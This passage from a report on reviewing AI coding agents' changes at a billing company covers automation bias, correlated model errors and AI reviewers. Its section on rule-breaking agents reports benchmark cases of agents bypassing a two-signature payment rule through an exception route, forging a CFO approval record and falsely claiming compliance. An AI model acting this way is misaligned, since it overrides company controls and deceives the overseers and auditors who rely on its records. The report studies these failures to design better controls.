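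In the first round, participants fixed 28% of the silent defects. After being shown how their first three solutions had done, they fixed 51% in the second round. The feedback may have helped, or they may have got used to the task. They still missed about half the defects, and in 79% of the misses they had rated their confidence at four or five out of five. An approver's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a change is sound. The time spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes when participants fixed the defect and 5.8 when they missed it.

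The task closest to accounting was to total a member's charges, with different treatment for approved, refunded and canceled amounts. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in that task, the best result of any, but only 8% in the hardest task. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of defects overall and beginners 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people, respectively. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. These results support the card standard's requirement for a human reviewer who knows secure coding, and suggest that experience with agents is no substitute for that knowledge.

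Labeling code as AI-written may not change how reviewers rate it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), participants reviewed four pieces of code, three with planted bugs. The experimenters randomly varied labels saying whether the author was junior or senior and whether the author had used AI. The seniority label biased the ratings, but the AI label didn't. Marking agents' changes in a log still helps with attribution, but a company shouldn't expect the mark alone to change how people review those changes.

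### Doctors who see the computer's answer first

Medicine has the clearest experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

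| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got most cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The simulated AI product was deliberately wrong unusually often, so the figures don't predict error rates in a clinic.

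Other simulations had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites one in which 223 health professionals were less accurate when given wrong AI advice than when given none. According to the review, people defer to AI more when its answer is harder to check independently.

Showing approvers the AI's reasoning may not help them prevent failures. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested physicians who had received a misleading answer from a model. Their answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the model's reasoning afterwards didn't reduce the effect, although the estimates are very imprecise. COSO and the card industry's council both want companies to store prompts, and the council also wants them to store the AI system's reasoning where possible. These records may help an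 auditor investigate a failure later, even if they don't help the approver prevent it.

A trial in real clinics gives a more reassuring result. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two groups apart, so doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot wholesale. But the comparison doesn't show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong, and human approval is meant to catch those errors.

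This matters for the order in which the billing company reviews its changes. If a human approver working alone would catch half of the faults the reviewing agent misses, the 60 faulty changes a year would fall to 30. If the approver first sees a note that the agent found no problems, and then catches only a fifth, 48 would go live. The company could avoid some of these additional faulty changes by having the approver record a decision before seeing the agent's.

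### More approvals can mean less safety

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a paper on supervising coding agents, argues that safety peaks when only some of an agent's actions are sent to a human for approval, because each request uses up attention. People also disagree about which actions need approval. When reviewers judged how risky 125 agent actions were, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where zero is chance and one is perfect.

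Suppose five of the billing company's 40 weekly changes touch revenue dates or card records, and those five contain three quarters of the serious faults. An approver who reads only those five carefully and catches 80% of their serious faults stops 60% of the total. An approver who has to read all 40, and whose catch rate falls to 30%, stops half as many. These rates are also invented, and a company would have to measure its own.

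Time is the obvious constraint on review. Checking 40 changes a week would take over seven hours at the 10.8 minutes that successful participants spent on each task in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Those tasks involved only a single function each. The same researchers interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted an AI's output without checking it carefully, and one said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". This makes it plausible that time pressure reduces care, but neither the remark nor the 97% approval rate among Claude Code users can measure that effect.

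### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If people struggle with the volume of approvals, companies will be tempted to add a second AI reviewer. How useful it is depends on how often both models err on the same case.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. In a larger set of 349 models, whose questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, which suggests that better models will not make more independent reviewers.

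Kim and colleagues' 60% is how often two models agreed on questions that both got wrong. It differs from the 60% miss rate in the billing example, because the billing company needs to know how often the reviewing agent misses a fault that the coding agent made. Some of the agreement may also come from flaws in the test, which *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found sometimes led models to agree on a "wrong" answer.

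Studies of numerical estimates can compare models with people more directly. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of unknown quantities. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. As far as the study could tell, models from the same family were no more alike than others.

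Averaging *n* estimates whose errors correlate at *r* is worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates, by a standard formula. At these correlations, two answers from the same model are worth 2 / 1.91, or 1.05, independent estimates, and answers from two different models are worth 2 / 1.59, or 1.26. A second model adds about a quarter of an independent estimate, while asking the same model again adds about a twentieth. Thirty answers from different models are worth only 1.65 independent estimates. These figures come from small models estimating quantities, so they won't carry over exactly to code review.

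The same formula doesn't apply to yes-or-no reviews, but correlated errors similarly reduce the benefit of a second reviewer. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults independently, 4% of faults get past both. If their misses correlate at 0.5, 12% do (0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8).

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) provides the best evidence on current coding agents. The two Amazon researchers used the histories of 140 open-source projects to build 280 chains of 20 programming requests, in which each request built on the code the agent had written for the previous ones. They ran ten agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. All ten failed to complete the same 16% of the chains, or about 45, on the first attempt. If their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Some requests are hard for anyone, so the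 result doesn't prove that the agents made identical mistakes, but a company that adds a second model mainly needs help with the hard changes.

Agents also rarely discover an earlier mistake by accident. They completed 95% of requests given one at a time but only 51% of the chains, largely because their later work depended on errors they hadn't noticed. *FeatureArc* (2026), another test of successive changes, found that agents failed to notice an earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that came after it. The billing company can't assume that the coding agent will find October's fault when it edits the same program in November.

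### A different reviewer or a better one?

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested pairs of reviews on 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by one Claude model. Two reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original.

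Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* that a different reviewer can even do harm. On 116 programming problems, one model wrote a solution, and a reviewing model could then rewrite it without running it. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by Codex GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
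| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review greatly improved Codex's programs, but when Codex reviewed Claude's, it broke 13 working programs and fixed only three broken ones. Newer models have replaced both, so their ranking matters less than how the harm arose. When a reviewer rewrites code, nobody reviews its changes. The billing company should therefore let its reviewing agent reject a change but not edit it.

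Cuadron and Gupta asked their ten models to accept or reject finished code without knowing who wrote it. Each model judged 1,090 faulty programs and 1,090 correct ones. The models were right 53% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Seven of them accepted 77% to 95% of the faulty code. If one of those seven reviewed the billing company's changes, the faulty share would fall only from 5% to between 3.9% and 4.8%, still above the 3% in the shared-model example.

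The other three models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. In a week with 38 correct changes, each would raise 16 to 22 false alarms. Somebody has to deal with those alarms, and may well start to override them by habit.

AI reviewers do better at finding bugs than at deciding whether to approve. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 real bugs from open-source projects and checked whether AI reviewers mentioned each one in their top five comments. The best reviewer, running on Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The difference suggests that people and AI overlook some of the same bugs, though the bugs that human reviewers missed and that surfaced later may also differ in kind. Still, an AI reviewer that finds this many missed bugs is a useful addition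 to a human one.

These results are compatible with Cuadron and Gupta's. A reviewer can list five possible problems, including the real one, without being able to tell whether the code is good enough to release. The faulty programs in Cuadron and Gupta's test had also satisfied the agent that wrote them, so their faults were the ones agents find hardest to see. The billing company's situation is similar, because its reviewing agent sees only what the coding agent considers finished.

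AI reviewers are less reliable at catching business-rule errors. In small experiments reported in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer found every textbook bug, such as a loop that stops one step early. For bugs that only someone who knew the business would recognize, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. The October change, which dated revenue too early, was probably a business-rule error. Giving the reviewing agent a written rule on when to count revenue might help more than adding a second model.

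### Do models favor their own work?

A reviewing agent might also be lenient because it prefers code that resembles its own. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that judge text and images and found that all of them favored their own output to some degree. It also found signs that models favored output from other models in the same family.

Part of this self-preference may be an artifact. A good model can rate its own answer highly because the answer is good, and an uncertain judge may favor a wrong answer whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes separating these effects by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and checking whether the preference remains. In a different kind of task, *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) found no sign that five leading models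 were more optimistic about their own research ideas than the other models were.

Kim and colleagues found that when they used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge overrated less accurate models because it counted a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This doesn't require favoritism, so hiding the author's identity from the reviewing agent would reduce any favoritism but wouldn't fix this problem. Shared mistakes are therefore a better reason than favoritism to use different models for writing and reviewing.

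### Agents that read the rule and broke it

Reviewers have more to catch if the agent breaks company rules to finish its work. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on tasks with a performance target that conflicted with ethical, legal or safety rules. Some versions of each task explicitly required the result, while others only pressured the agent to reach it. Violation rates ranged from 0% to 62.8%, and most models broke the rules in at least a quarter of cases.

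In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in conditions closer to ordinary compliance work. They built seven imaginary organizations with staff directories, internal documents and work tools, and ran 12 open models through 97 scenarios. In each scenario, the agent could fully complete its task only by breaking a rule, such as one requiring two signatures on a payment. The pressure came from instructions to keep going until the job was done, not from a numerical target.

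When the rule was in an internal document, agents broke it in 32.2% of runs without this pressure and 43.6% with it. When the user had stated the same rule in the request, they broke it in 4.7% and 8.5% of runs. The agents had usually seen the rule, since it had appeared on screen before 98.3% of the document-rule violations under pressure. In one run, an agent needed a second signature to release a research grant. It tried to sign in an authorized person's name, but the payment tool rejected the attempt. It then paid through an exception meant for payments that a bank had returned.

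In another run, an agent submitted a regulatory return after falsely recording that the chief financial officer had approved it by email. An auditor who found that note in the audit trail might accept it as evidence of approval. Companies should therefore collect approvals through a system that the agent can't write to. Some agents also wrongly reported afterwards that they had complied, so their summaries aren't reliable evidence either.

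Under pressure, violation rates for document rules ranged from 1.0% for one model to 89.7% for another. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models, and they designed every scenario so that the agent had to stop short or break a rule. Real work presents that choice much less often, and a real agent could ask someone for the missing signature. The results don't predict how often a company's agent will break rules, but they suggest two easy precautions. A company can repeat the important rules in each request, and it can disable emergency overrides for agents, since agents most often broke rules by using these overrides in the runs the researchers examined closely.

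### From the laboratory to an audited company

No experiment described here tested a control that an auditor relies on, and laboratory results could understate or overstate how well such a control works. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had never seen the code before and lost nothing by being wrong, whereas an employee at the billing company knows the program and may lose her job over a mistake. But two thirds of the tasks in the study contained a defect. An approver who sees one faulty change in 20 may become less watchful, as one of the interviewed AI users reported doing once the AI seemed to be working well. Participants also directed the agent themselves, so the study doesn't show how well an independent approver would do.

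There is some direct evidence that company code is harder for AI reviewers. When Yang and colleagues repeated their test on 800 changes from two very large private code collections, the reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5%. More of the bugs in these changes required knowledge of the wider project.

A company could measure how well its own control works by testing it with known faults. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes such a test of a whole approval process. Its developers put 65 planted defects and 69 clean changes through their automatic checks and an AI reviewer, which together stopped 64 of the defects. The reviewing model they chose also wrongly rejected 40 of the 69 clean changes, so the score on defects alone would have made the process look more accurate than it was.

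If a person invents the planted defects, the test may understate how often the reviewing agent misses the coding agent's real mistakes, because the reviewing agent has no particular reason to share that person's blind spots. The billing company should also test with faults that its coding agent made and somebody found later, such as the wrong revenue dates.

The company could add two such faults a week to the normal queue of 40 changes and block them from reaching the live system. Reviewers would know that tests happen but not which changes are tests. The company would randomly assign each change to one of four arrangements: a human alone, the reviewing agent alone, a human who sees the agent's verdict first, or a human who decides before seeing it. It would count missed faults, false alarms and minutes spent. To measure the effect of volume, it could send the approver only the riskiest changes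 in some weeks.

Sixty faults per arrangement would be enough to tell a 20% miss rate from a 60% one, since the expected misses are 12 and 36. At two faults a week, testing all four arrangements would take more than two years. Most companies would therefore have to compare only two, which would take just over a year. A reviewer that missed none of its 60 faults could still have a true miss rate of about 5%. After a model update, the company would need to repeat every test that involved the reviewing agent but could keep the results for people working alone.
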